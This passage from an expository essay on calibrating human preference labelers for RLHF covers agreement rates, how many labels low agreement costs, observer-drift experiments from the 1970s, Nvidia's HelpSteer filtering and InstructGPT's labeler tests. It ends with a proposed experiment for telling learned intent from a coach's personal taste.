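The models improved anyway. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness written by Anthropic's researchers, the reward model picked the better response 86% of the time, while people in another lab's study averaged 75%. This is stronger evidence than the crowdworkers' approval of the final model, because the test didn't depend on their taste. The largest reward model also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it had learned only from crowdworkers. We would expect this if many of the workers' mistakes were random and averaged out in training.

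Bai and colleagues considered the usual checks, gold items and agreement scores. These suit a fixed set of items, but Anthropic's workers created their own items by talking to the model. The researchers tried having workers review each other's conversations, but found that agreement between a conversation's author and its reviewer was a bad guide to quality. Choosing between responses got harder as conversations became more sophisticated, so workers who took on difficult topics often got lower scores. Frequent model updates also kept changing what people were comparing.

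Next, the researchers tried judging workers by how well they reviewed other people's conversations, but the results matched poorly with the researchers' own spot-checks. An agreement score would have rewarded workers for keeping conversations easy. A team with the same problem could have everyone judge the same set of finished conversations, which would at least hold the topic and the model constant.

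### What else differed between the projects

Differences other than calibration could also explain the 14-point gap between 63% and 77%. Judging a summary against a short post is a narrower task than judging a conversation on any topic, and the two companies hired different people in different ways. OpenAI also kept only labelers who agreed with its researchers often enough, and later dismissed the weakest performers.

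Selection alone can raise labelers' average agreement with the researchers by several percentage points, even if no labeler improves. For example, if ten applicants would agree with the researchers at evenly spaced rates from 56% to 74%, their average would be 65%. If a test ranks them correctly and the researchers keep the top five, the average rises to 70%.

A fairer comparison is between the 2020 summarization project and its 2019 predecessor, because people judged summaries of Reddit posts in both. Researchers agreed with each other about equally well in the two projects, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.48 in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020, which suggests that the comparisons were about equally hard. Kappa between labelers and researchers, however, rose from 0.17 to 0.54. The new way of working very likely contributed to so large a rise. But it combined stricter selection, paid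 training, feedback, data collection in batches, and two options per item instead of four, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from continuing contact.

Even a change in question format can alter which items labelers disagree about. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 items from Anthropic's dataset in two ways. The students rated each response separately from 1 to 5, and at another time chose between the two responses or marked them as equal. Two students judged each item. Overall agreement was similar in both formats (weighted kappa 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for choices), but only about a quarter of the items that caused strong disagreement in one format did so in the other.

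A student's ratings and choices expressed the same preference 60% of the time. Two different students using the same format agreed almost as often, 54% of the time with ratings and 59% with choices. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous under all conditions, and that disagreement depends largely on the format and the annotators. Their design probably exaggerates this dependence, because with only two judgments per item, one careless answer can make a clear item look ambiguous. The lists of ambiguous items would therefore have differed somewhat even if the format had made no difference. Still, if agreement rates depend on the format as well as the people, comparing rates from different projects is a poor way to judge calibration.

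### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published experiment that varies ongoing feedback to preference labelers and keeps everything else the same. The nearest studies each change something else too:

- *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) compares 7 internal annotators with 40 external ones. One feedback loop gave annotators immediate, personal replies, while the other ran through an intermediary who met the researchers weekly and decided what to pass on. But the internal annotators were older and generally more experienced, and earned an hourly wage, while the external ones earned money only for conversations that the researchers accepted.
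- In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021), crowdworkers wrote difficult test questions and received detailed feedback after each of three practice rounds. Only the top 80% went on each time, so about half of the original group could remain at the end.
- *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) examines what people learn from annotating itself. Annotators labeled techniques of social influence before and after a long stretch of work. They became faster, but agreement between them hardly moved, from 0.319 to 0.327 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Experts improved slightly (0.383 to 0.405) and non-experts not at all (0.290 to 0.286).

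The last result is a useful baseline. If practice alone adds so little, a clear rise in agreement on a well-run preference project probably has another cause, which could be feedback, selection, or easier items.

The missing experiment would not be expensive. Researchers could hire and train labelers as usual, then give feedback to a random half of them. Both halves would later judge the same new pairs, and researchers who had given no feedback would provide the reference choices. Detecting a rise in agreement from 72% to 77% would take roughly 1,190 pairs, or about 60 hours of a researcher's time at three minutes per pair. The actual number would be somewhat higher because judgments by the same labeler aren't independent, and the team would need enough labelers for the two halves to be comparable.

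### What a point of agreement is worth

Developers can also deal with inconsistency by buying more labels. To see how many they need, suppose researchers would choose the accurate answer over the lively one in a share s of some large set of pairs. A labeler makes the same choice as the researchers with probability a, and errs at random otherwise. Labelers then choose the accurate answer in a share

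$$t = as + (1-a)(1-s) = (1-a) + (2a-1)s$$

When s changes by one point, t changes by only 2a − 1 points. That is 0.54 points if agreement is 77% and 0.26 if it is 63%. To recover s from the labels, researchers have to divide by 2a − 1, which magnifies the sampling error by the same factor. Since sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels n, equal precision requires

$$n \propto \frac{1}{(2a-1)^2}, \qquad \left(\frac{0.54}{0.26}\right)^2 \approx 4.3$$

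(This treats the sampling error of t as constant, which is close to true unless one answer nearly always wins.) On the same task, then, a team with 63% agreement needs about 4.3 times as many labels as a team with 77%:

| Agreement with researchers | Labels worth as much as 10,000 at 77% |
|---|---|
| 63% | about 43,000 |
| 72% | about 15,000 |
| 77% | 10,000 |
| 85% | about 6,000 |
| 95% | about 3,600 |

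At three minutes per label, 43,000 labels take about 2,150 hours and 10,000 take 500. If calibration caused the rise in agreement from 63% to 77%, it would pay for itself as long as it cost less than labelers' wages for the roughly 1,650 hours saved. Researchers also make mistakes, at a rate estimated earlier from the same summarization data. If the same researchers judge both teams, these mistakes don't change the ratio between the two label counts, because they shrink both values of 2a − 1 by the same factor.

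The formula probably overstates the harm from low agreement, because people make most of their random errors on close comparisons, where the choice matters least.

The formula also supports Stiennon and colleagues' decision to collect only one label for most comparisons. Taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. By the formula, a label at 77% agreement carries about as much information as 1.5 labels at 72%, but a majority vote takes three labels. Using the same labeling time on new pairs therefore yields about twice as much information.

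### Errors that more labels cannot fix

All of this assumes random errors. It doesn't apply to what *Beyond Consensus* calls systematic variation, such as a mistake that many labelers share.

Anthropic's workers made one such mistake. They often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work, although the detailed instructions told them to view any link with great suspicion. Suppose 70% of labelers prefer the response with the invented link, but every researcher would reject it. With 100 labels on such pairs, the estimate is 70%, give or take 9 points. With 10,000 labels, the margin shrinks to 0.9 points. The extra labels make the estimate more precise, but the reward model still learns to prefer the wrong response.

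An overall agreement rate doesn't show which kind of error a team makes, so researchers also need to look at what labelers get wrong. Labelers on one team might each err at random on 23% of pairs, while those on another are always right except on the 23% of pairs that contain a link, where they are all wrong. Both teams match the researchers 77% of the time. A majority vote of three labelers would be right about 87% of the time on the first team but still 77% on the second. Buying more labels helps only the first team, while feedback or a clearer rule about links could help the second a great deal.

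### Why removing weak labels did not help

In the summarization project, the reward model did not improve when researchers removed low-confidence labels or the workers who agreed least with the researchers, even though noisy labels are worth so little.

The same arithmetic suggests why. If training counts every label equally, the signal from N labels is proportional to N times the average of 2a − 1, while the noise is proportional to √N. Adding a small group of labels therefore helps if its 2a − 1 is more than half the average. With average agreement of 73%, the average is 0.46 and the cutoff is 0.23, or about 61.5% agreement. The weakest labels on the summarization project had about 65% agreement, just good enough to keep. A labeler who chooses at random has 50% agreement, which is below the cutoff, and should be removed.

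If feedback works, correcting a weak labeler is better than removing them or leaving them uncorrected. When a labeler improves from 65% to 73%, their labels are worth more than twice as much as before, while removing that labeler gains nothing.

### Agreement in recent datasets

Developers of the leading models rarely release their preference labels. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook on RLHF, that the largest recent public sets of human preference labels come from Nvidia's HelpSteer series. Nvidia reports much higher agreement for these datasets than the projects of 2020–2022 did, but mostly because it measured agreement after removing labels that disagreed.

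The newest of them, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), collected 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Scale AI managed the general, scientific and programming tasks, and a company called Translated managed the tasks in languages other than English. Three to five people independently judged each pair on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and each gave a reason in a sentence or two. Nvidia then kept the three judgments that were closest together, and dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart. The remaining judgments had a weighted kappa of 0.890.

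Keeping the three closest judgments guarantees some agreement. If five people toss coins to choose between two answers, at least three will make the same choice, so the three closest judgments always agree perfectly. A longer scale weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports agreement on Nvidia's previous dataset before and after filtering. Weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw judgments. Without collecting new judgments, Nvidia raised it to 0.843 by keeping the three closest judgments for each pair and removing pairs with widely spread judgments, and to 0.878 by also removing pairs that averaged out to a tie. The raw figure is about what Dsouza and Kovatchev found among students after an hour of training, though the items and scales differ.

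Nvidia did use calibration when collecting ratings for the same pairs. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) worked with Scale AI during collection to clarify how the guidelines applied to edge cases, such as how to rate helpfulness when a prompt is unclear. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706, but over the same period they began keeping only the three closest ratings, and Scale AI removed annotators who often disagreed with others. A final filter raised kappa to 0.791. In total, they and Scale AI excluded about half of all annotations, so the effect of the clarifications is unknown. With the excluded annotations restored, Zhang and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.389.

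Such heavy filtering may still be worthwhile. A reward model built on Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a standard test, when trained on HelpSteer2's roughly 10,000 pairs, and 73.9% when trained on Anthropic's much larger 2022 dataset. This may not contradict the finding that removing labels doesn't help, because HelpSteer2 also had responses from stronger models and detailed ratings instead of simple choices. Filtering removes real differences of taste along with mistakes.

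HelpSteer3 also hints that vendors calibrate labelers in ways their clients don't control. Annotators at Scale AI mostly called one response clearly better, while ratings from annotators at Translated clustered around a tie. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments, or that Translated's prompts, which were in other languages, were easier and the responses therefore closer in quality. Kappa was above 0.85 for both vendors, but agreement within each group couldn't show which explanation was right, whereas having both vendors label the same few hundred pairs would have.

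## Experiments in which observers adopted their checker's standard

When labelers come to agree with the researchers who check them, they may have learned what the developer wants, or only what those researchers like. Ordinary projects can't separate the two, because the people who check the labels usually helped write the guidelines. Some 1970s experiments with observers of children's behavior come closer to separating them, because the observers changed how they interpreted a written code to suit whoever was checking.

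Psychologists used the observers' records to judge whether a treatment had made a child less disruptive. Wildman (1974), in *A Comparison of Two Training Procedures for Maintaining Inter-Rater Reliability*, reproduces one of the codes observers used, which has nine categories and about ten pages of definitions. Observers watch for 20 seconds, write for 10, and start again. A child who turns around counts as "orienting" only after turning more than 90 degrees, measured by the chin. A yawn counts as a vocalization, but a sneeze doesn't. Twiddling a pencil counts as playing only if the child is attending to the pencil instead of the assigned work, which the observer has to decide within seconds.

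Preference labelers are in a similar position, since their written instructions also leave some cases open.

### Two checkers with different definitions

In *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data* (1973), Romanczyk, Kent and colleagues gave two assessors slightly different versions of one code. The versions differed on four of nine categories, according to Lipinski (1974), in *The Effects of Expectancy and Parenthood on Observations by Parents*, a thesis that reviews this research. In some sessions the researchers told observers that one of the assessors would check them, and said which one. In fact both assessors recorded the same behavior at the same time. In other sessions the observers did not know that anyone was checking. Lipinski gives the average agreement:

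| Check | Agreement with observers |
|---|---|
| By the assessor the observers expected | 0.77 |
| By the other assessor, at the same time | 0.53 |
| Secret | 0.33 |

Both assessors checked the same records, so tired observers or a difficult child can't explain the 24-point gap between the first two rows. The observers had moved their definitions toward those of the person they expected to check them. Lipinski's description suggests that the named assessor varied between sessions. If so, the observers were switching between two sets of definitions.

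The further fall, from 0.53 to 0.33, needs another explanation, because observers had no reason to match the second assessor in either case. When they thought nobody was checking, they recorded less disruptive behavior than both assessors did, so they were probably watching less closely. Taplin and Reid note that the observers had at least three months' training and experience.

An agreement of 0.33 would be disastrous for choices between two outputs, where chance alone gives 0.50, but observers' agreement often has a different meaning. Wildman, for example, left out intervals in which both observers saw nothing. Suppose an assessor records ten disruptive acts, an observer records six, and they coincide on four. Agreement on that measure is

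$$\frac{4}{10 + 6 - 4} \approx 0.33$$

even if the two also agreed on hundreds of quiet intervals.

The effect of checking observers secretly also varies widely between studies. Reid and DeMaster (1972), in *The Efficacy of the Spot-Check Procedure in Maintaining the Reliability of Data*, trained one pair of observers and told them they would be watching different children, but had them watch the same child for part of each day. Agreement fell from 82% on the last day of training to 27% the next day, and never rose above 42% in the following nine days. Among Wildman's 16 observers, however, agreement averaged 68% when they knew about the check and 64% when they didn't.

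Midway through Reid and DeMaster's study, four other observers happened to hear a lecture in their psychology course about an earlier experiment in which Reid had secretly checked people like them. Their agreement rose almost to the required level that day and fell again the next. Four people and one lecture are weak evidence, but researchers shouldn't expect a warning about drift to keep labelers careful for long.

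For preference labeling, the gap between the two assessors is more worrying than the drop in agreement when checks were secret. More frequent checks might fix inattention, but if the same person always does them, the checks also give labelers more chances to learn that person's version of the guidelines.

### Expectation and praise

The observers in that experiment were responding to a person. Other experiments tested whether observers would also skew their records toward a result the researchers hoped for.

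Expecting a result seems to have had little effect on what observers recorded. Lipinski describes an experiment in which Kent, O'Leary, Diament and Dietz told one group of observers to expect disruption to decrease on the treatment tapes and another to expect no change. Disruption was in fact no lower on those tapes than on the earlier ones. The observers' overall impressions, given on a questionnaire, followed these expectations, but their records of specific behaviors did not. An earlier experiment by Kass and O'Leary did find biased records, though the effect was small. The tapes in that experiment showed a dramatic improvement, so observers who expected disruption to increase could see that it hadn't.

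In *Field Evaluation of Observer Bias Under Covert and Overt Monitoring*, Skindrud tried the same thing in family homes. Most of the observers, women hired for the project, knew which families were in treatment. Lipinski reports no significant difference between their records and those of uninformed observers. But there were only one or two uninformed observers, so Skindrud could easily have missed a moderate bias.

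Expectation had a clearer effect when researchers also reacted to the data. O'Leary, Kent and Kanowitz (1975), in *Shaping Data Collection Congruent with Experimental Hypotheses*, had four observers record four kinds of disruptive behavior from classroom videotapes. They labeled one set of tapes "baseline" and the other "treatment", but had matched the sets so that each behavior was equally common in both. They told observers to expect two target behaviors to decrease during treatment and two control behaviors to stay the same. During the treatment tapes, the experimenter praised observers when they reported decreases in the target behaviors.

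The observers then recorded the target behaviors less often, even though those behaviors were just as common as before. Their records of the control behaviors did not change, so they had not simply become tired or more lenient overall.

(The experimenter also gave negative feedback. According to the paper's abstract, this followed reports of no change or an increase in the control behaviors, which contradicts the instructions. It may be a slip for the target behaviors, since Lipinski describes O'Leary's method as rewarding data that fit the hypothesis and criticizing data that didn't. If it isn't a slip, the observers resisted feedback that conflicted with what they had been told to expect.)

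Together, these experiments suggest that feedback shifted observers' counts when belief in a prediction alone did not. They don't show that feedback would work without the prediction, because O'Leary and colleagues gave all four observers both. A fuller design would include many more observers and a group that received praise for lower counts but no prediction.

O'Leary and colleagues concluded that researchers should avoid feedback that depends on what observers report. That advice still allows a researcher to correct a labeler who missed a wrong date, since the labeler can check the date. The experimenter in 1975 rewarded observers for reporting a particular result, whether or not the tape showed it. A researcher does the same by telling labelers that the team is pleased the new model won more comparisons this week, and perhaps by "correcting" a choice that was a matter of taste.

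A later, larger study also found that feedback can bias records. Lerman, Tetreault and colleagues (2010), in *Applying Signal-Detection Theory to the Study of Observer Accuracy and Bias*, had 61 people record aggression in videotapes of acted scenes between teachers and children. As in the blood-cell experiment, the researchers distinguished accuracy from bias. Brief feedback and incentives reliably biased what people recorded, and clearer definitions of aggression changed this only moderately. Better-written guidelines alone may therefore not protect preference labels from badly aimed feedback.

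### Why a preference may bend more easily than a count

In the experiment by Kent and colleagues, expectation changed overall impressions but not records of specific acts. Lipinski found the same pattern with seven parents, who each watched four ten-minute tapes of children. The tapes contained equal numbers of positive and negative behaviors, but Lipinski gave the parents a favorable expectation about one child and an unfavorable one about another. The parents' counts of behaviors did not differ significantly between these two tapes, but their general ratings were significantly worse for the child on the "negative" tape. Seven parents are too few to rule out a small effect on the counts.

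Choosing the better of two outputs is more like giving an overall impression than counting how often a child leaves a chair. Labelers may therefore be open to suggestion even when nobody gives them feedback. Suppose researchers announce that a new model should be less sycophantic. Labelers who recognize its style may then notice less flattery in its outputs, which would raise its win rate. O'Leary and colleagues could detect this bias because they knew that the behavior on the tapes hadn't changed. Preference researchers have no matched tapes, so they would take the higher win rate as evidence of a better model.

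Researchers can avoid the problem with little effort. They can hide which model wrote each output and avoid sharing their hopes for the new model in the labelers' channel. To learn whether a specific fault has become rarer, they can ask labelers to mark each instance of it instead of relying only on their overall preference between outputs.

### Partners who drift together

Observers also take their standard from each other. Kent and colleagues noticed that groups of observers recorded different amounts of disruption even when nobody had told them what to expect. According to Lipinski, they found in a follow-up experiment that groups modified the code through informal conversation. Members of a group agreed well with each other but not necessarily with other groups.

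In a 1973 passage that Wildman quotes, O'Leary and Kent warned that such differences were large enough to distort the apparent effect of a treatment if different groups observed different conditions. The differences were also unstable, so researchers could not remove them with a fixed adjustment to each group's data. A developer that finds one vendor's labelers more lenient than another's would have the same difficulty, because a correction estimated this month might be wrong by the next.

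Wildman tested whether better training would help. A graduate student trained four pairs of observers and answered all their questions. Four other pairs watched the same tapes but worked out their own reading of the code, while the trainer sat in the room and declined to answer their questions. After seven hours of training, everyone coded six new tapes.

Average agreement was 66.1% in both groups, but the pairs with a trainer recorded significantly more disruptive behavior. A researcher who looked only at agreement would have concluded that both groups applied the same standard equally well. Observers also agreed more with their own partner (70%) than with members of other pairs in their group (62%), although all the pairs in a group had discussed the code together.

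Wildman therefore recommends that observers take their questions to one trainer and not to each other. That should make a team more consistent, but the experiment with two assessors shows that observers who learn the code from one person also learn that person's peculiar readings of it. Wildman had no separate reference coding, so it isn't clear whether the trainer's group was more accurate or only closer to the trainer.

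*The effects of feedback on observer reliability* describes an experiment that did include a reference coding. The researchers had observers work in pairs and varied what they told them about their performance. Some pairs learned how well they agreed with each other and with the reference, some learned only how well they agreed with each other, and some learned nothing. Agreement then moved as follows:

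| Feedback | Agreement within the pair | Agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| On both kinds of agreement | Rose | Rose |
| Only on agreement within the pair | Rose | Fell |
| None | Fell | Fell |

The experiment in the middle row is the clearest demonstration of consensual drift in this literature. If two people know only whether they matched, they can improve their score by copying each other's habits, even if those habits are wrong. In all three conditions, partners agreed more with each other than with members of other pairs.

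On the summarization project, researchers could show each labeler the items in the shared pool on which a colleague chose differently. If labelers see only the disagreement, they get the kind of feedback that made pairs agree more and match the reference less. Researchers should add a reference answer and a reason, or keep the comparison to themselves and use it only to find items worth discussing.

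The top row supports calibration, because observers who heard how they compared with the reference kept improving on both measures. It also means they would probably have adopted any mistake in the reference. The experiment couldn't show this, because its reference was correct by definition.

### How common drift is in practice

Kazdin (1977), in *Artifact, Bias, and Complexity of Assessment*, reviewed the evidence on drift, expectation, feedback, complicated codes and the effects of observers knowing they are being checked. Kazdin pointed out that psychologists had mostly argued about which formula to use for agreement, but any formula is misleading if these biases have inflated the agreement. The review also recommends ways to reduce the biases.

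Some observational researchers now routinely take precautions like these. In *Investigating the Impact of AI-Supported Self-Coaching as a Professional Development Model*, a recent study of teachers in early childhood classrooms, a second observer independently coded at least 30% of sessions. The researchers chose these sessions at random and didn't tell the main observer which they were. Neither observer knew the study's hypotheses or which phase of the program they were watching. Both had practiced on examples with reference codes and received booster training when they needed it. But they had to reach 80% agreement with the researcher before starting, so the study still depended on how that person interpreted the code.

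Drift doesn't always occur. *Assessing the inter- & intra-reliability of a customised volleyball performance analysis system* found very little change in how matches were coded over nine months, though it cites an earlier sports study in which coding had shifted after one week and again after four. In *Good role models*, a study of how parents brush their teeth, all the observers passed a strict test before they began, but one still drifted. The researchers discovered this only because a second person had coded ten randomly chosen videos without seeing the first observer's results. These single cases can't show how often drift happens.

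### From coding behavior to choosing outputs

None of these experiments involved preference labelers, and several had very few participants, so the effect sizes are a poor guide to what would happen on a labeling project. The direction of the effects is more useful, though some effects should carry over better than others.

Agreement would probably fall less under secret checks for labelers than it did for observers. An observer who looks away for five seconds misses whatever the child did, while a labeler can reread both outputs before choosing. Ordinary lapses of attention should therefore affect labelers less, though those who lose interest can still click at random.

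Adopting the checker's standard seems more likely to carry over to preference labeling. Observers did it even though their code was precise enough to specify the position of a child's chin. Preference guidelines leave much more open, such as how to weigh a lively answer against an accurate one, so labelers have more room to rely on what they know of the researcher. They also have more reason to study the researcher's taste. Wildman's students were earning course credit, whereas the summarization project let go of labelers who agreed too little with its researchers.

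However, observers could match an assessor only if they knew who it was and how that person read the code. Most labelers don't know who will check a given item. If several researchers share the checking and send corrections without their names, labelers can't tailor their choices to any one of them, and their safest strategy is to follow the standards the researchers share. This helps only if the researchers differ and each checks a fair share of the work. On a small project where one person sends every correction, labelers will know who it is even without a name.

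## Telling learned intent from learned taste in preference data

Observers in the 1973 experiment moved toward the standard of whichever assessor they expected to check them. If preference labelers do the same with the researchers who coach them, agreement rates won't show it, because a labeler's agreement with a researcher rises whether the labeler has learned what the developer wants or only what that researcher likes.

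Suppose a researcher and a labeler judge the same 100 pairs of outputs. On 90 pairs, the researcher chooses the output that the developer would endorse on reflection. On the other 10, the researcher picks a plain paragraph over a bulleted list out of a personal dislike of lists, although the developer would prefer the list. After a month of corrections, the labeler's agreement with the researcher has risen from 70 pairs to 80. This could have happened in two very different ways:

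| | Matches on the 90 pairs | Matches on the 10 list pairs | Agreement with the researcher | Choices the developer would endorse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 68 | 2 | 70 | 76 |
| After learning the intent | 79 | 1 | 80 | 88 |
| After learning the dislike of lists | 70 | 10 | 80 | 70 |

(Each pair has only two outputs, so a labeler who disagrees with the researcher about a list makes the choice the developer wants.)

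In the last row, the labeler has become worse at the job while agreeing more with the researcher. A labeler who followed the intent perfectly would agree with this researcher on only 90 pairs, so a higher figure would be a warning sign. In practice nobody knows what that limit is, because the researchers' choices are usually the only record of what the developer wants.

### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

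Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the labelers' preferences depended on the instructions, on the fact that labeling was a paid job, and on who gave the instructions. They count themselves, and by proxy OpenAI, among the people whose preferences the model learned, because they wrote the instructions and answered questions about edge cases in the chat room. Customers also influenced the model through the prompts they submitted, and the waitlist for becoming a customer had started with OpenAI employees.

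The researchers' taste could affect the data even before anyone asked a question. During screening, applicants ranked outputs that the researchers had also ranked, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement, so applicants who shared the researchers' taste were more likely to be hired.

InstructGPT's excessive hedging is hard to classify as learned intent or learned taste. The researchers suspect it came from their instruction to reward epistemic humility. They wanted a model that admits uncertainty, but they list the excessive hedging among the model's mistakes. Their instructions for the final evaluations describe a case where hedging is wrong. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should reject the premise instead of answering that it's "not totally clear".

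If the researchers' suspicion is right, labelers learned a broader rule than intended. A researcher who personally liked caution would have approved of those labels, and agreement would have looked excellent. The researchers could have tested their explanation by training a second reward model on labels made without the humility instruction.

### Labelers who copy examples and guess what clients want

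Instructions can teach people things the writer didn't intend. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 datasets of test questions for language models, which crowdworkers wrote after reading a few samples. On average, 73% of a dataset's samples followed one dominant wording, and so did about 60% of the workers' questions. For a task about how long events last, all the samples used the phrase "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions, although there are many other ways to ask about duration. In five datasets, the workers used the dominant wording more often than the samples did.

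To check whether the samples were responsible, Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students write questions for two of the tasks, with and without samples. In one task, the dominant wording appeared in 68% of the questions written with samples and 38% of those written without them. In the other, it appeared in 32% and 8%. The exact sizes of these differences are unreliable with only ten people, but both differences are large.

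Calibration relies heavily on examples, such as corrected choices and practice items with explanations. Labelers who choose between two outputs have less room to copy examples than people who write questions, but they can still pick up unintended preferences from them. If the shorter output happens to win in eight of ten examples about accuracy, labelers may conclude that short answers are better. Before using a set of examples, researchers should check that the winning outputs aren't mostly of one length, format or tone.

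Labelers also try to work out what the people paying them want. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks at two companies that label images for clients, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. A reviewer in Buenos Aires recalled being entirely sure of an interpretation until the client rejected the work, and then concluding, "I had been wrong all along." On another project, the team had to invent its own categories for vehicles at a gas station. Some members worried that they didn't know what the client expected, and the quality analyst described trying to guess what the client would value most.

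Calibration is, in a sense, supposed to teach labelers to ask what the client wants. But these labelers had little information about that, because questions and corrections passed through several layers of staff and many labelers didn't know what product the labels were for. They also tended to accept a correction as the truth rather than as one person's interpretation.

Few of them experienced this as pressure. On a project in Sofia, labelers sorted photographed faces by age, sex and ethnicity, using the client's categories. The labeler who managed the project said that everything was clear and that nobody had asked any questions. Researchers therefore can't find learned taste just by asking labelers whose judgment they are following, because labelers who have absorbed someone else's categories may sincerely regard them as obvious. (Miceli and colleagues studied only two companies in depth,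 and a language barrier limited many of the interviews in Sofia.)

Other labelers conform knowingly. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania et al., 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labeling, describes workers, particularly in the Global South, who suppress their own views and guess what the requester wants because they fear losing pay. Researchers can't tell from the label alone whether someone conformed out of conviction or fear.

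### What InstructGPT's tests rule out

Ouyang and colleagues ran two tests of whether their models had learned only the preferences of the people who produced the training data. In the first, held-out labelers, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the training labelers did.

For the second test, the researchers split their own labelers into five groups. They trained reward models on the choices of four groups, tested them on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been held out once. The reward models predicted 69.6 ± 0.9% of the held-out group's choices, compared with 72.4 ± 0.4% for labelers in their training data.

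The reward models' accuracy fell by less than three points on new labelers. It would have fallen much closer to 50% if the models had mostly learned the quirks of individual labelers, so this is good evidence that they did not overfit to individuals. Training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted a new labeler's choices almost as well as another labeler's choices would have.

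But high accuracy on a held-out group of labelers is no evidence against a taste that all the labelers shared. The five groups had passed the same screening, worked for the same researchers and had access to the same chat room. Any taste they all picked up there would appear in both the training groups and the test group, and would raise the score. Suppose that uncoached labelers would split evenly on 10% of pairs, so no reward model could predict more than half of their choices on those pairs. If researchers coach everyone to prefer the hedged answer and 90% of labelers comply, a reward model can predict 90% of those choices. This raises its overall accuracy by four percentage points, whether or not the developer wants hedging.

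Parmar and colleagues found the same weakness in their question datasets. The dominant wording was as common in the test questions as in the training questions, so ordinary test scores overstated the models' ability. Smaller models trained only on questions with that wording scored 56 on test questions that shared it and 42 on the rest. The gap was narrower for larger models, which scored 55 and 50.

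InstructGPT's held-out labelers were more independent than the five groups because nobody had screened them for agreement with the researchers. But they still needed instructions for judging the outputs, and if they used the same ones as the training labelers, they were also exposed to any taste written into those instructions.

GPT-3 was also too weak a baseline to expose a taste for hedging. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. An output can hedge too much and still be better than one that doesn't follow the user's instruction. A more informative test would have compared InstructGPT with a version trained without the humility instruction, using judges who had never seen that instruction.

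### A test with two coaches

Researchers can separate intent from taste better if they vary who coaches the labelers. They assign labelers at random to researcher A or researcher B, who use the same written guidelines and spend the same time on feedback. Each group has its own channel, so A's labelers don't read B's replies. After a few weeks, A and B independently judge a fresh set of pairs, and all the labelers judge the same pairs. Labelers shouldn't know whose choices they will be scored against, or they may cater to that person.

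A panel of similar labelers gets the written rules and equal practice time, but no coaching. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Labelers | Agreement with A | Agreement with B |
|---|---|---|
| Coached by A | 80% | 71% |
| Coached by B | 73% | 76% |
| Written rules only | 72% | 69% |

A's labelers agree with A nine points more often than with B. B's labelers agree with B three points more often than with A. The average of these two advantages measures learned taste:

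$$T = \frac{(0.80 - 0.71) + (0.76 - 0.73)}{2} = 0.06$$

The average is needed because one coach may be easier to agree with. Here even the uncoached panel agrees with A three points more often than with B, so a team that looked only at A's labelers would overestimate the effect of coaching, and one that looked only at B's would underestimate it.

When coaches A and B choose the same output, a labeler matches either both of them or neither, so the advantage comes entirely from pairs on which the coaches disagree. Suppose they disagree on 25 of every 100 pairs, and A's labelers side with A on 17 of those 25 while B's labelers side with A on 11. Then 6 choices in every 100 (17 minus 11) depend on which coach a labeler got.

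The uncoached panel sides with A on 14 of the 25 pairs, so each coach moved their labelers three pairs toward their own view. On the 75 pairs where the coaches agree, the panel matches them on 58, A's labelers on 63 and B's on 62. Coaching raised labelers' agreement with their own coach by an average of 7.5 points, 4.5 from pairs where the coaches agree and 3 from pairs where they disagree. A team with only one coach would see a rise of seven or eight points and might count it all as progress toward the developer's intent.

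Some of the measured "taste" may be intent. If B has misread a written rule, labelers who side with A on that rule have learned what the developer intended. Someone who helped write the developer's policy should therefore judge the disputed pairs without knowing who chose what. Labelers have learned a taste only where the policy gives no reason to prefer their coach's choice.

The opposite problem arises when A and B share a taste, perhaps because they have worked together for years. They would make the same choice on the affected pairs, so the advantage would be zero. Researchers can instead collect the pairs on which most coached labelers chose differently from most of the uncoached panel, and look for a sentence in the guidelines that supports the coached choice. If they find one, coaching probably explained a rule that the panel had missed. If they don't, the coaches taught something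 that isn't in the rules, and the developer has to decide whether to add it.

Even an uncoached panel can't reveal a taste that comes from the guidelines themselves, because the panel reads them too. On the InstructGPT project, such a panel would have read the instruction to reward humility. Detecting that instruction's effect would take another group that sees only a short question such as "Which answer is better?"

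No published project seems to have run this test on preference labelers, although it would not take much work. Each group has to make about 65 judgments of disputed pairs to reliably distinguish labelers who side with A on 17 of 25 such pairs from labelers who do so on 11. The coaches would each need to judge about 260 pairs to find 65 on which they disagree, which takes each coach 13 hours at three minutes per pair. As with the earlier estimates, the real requirement is somewhat higher. Each coach also needs at least ten or so labelers, so that one unusual person can't decide the result.

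### Applying a standard or giving an opinion

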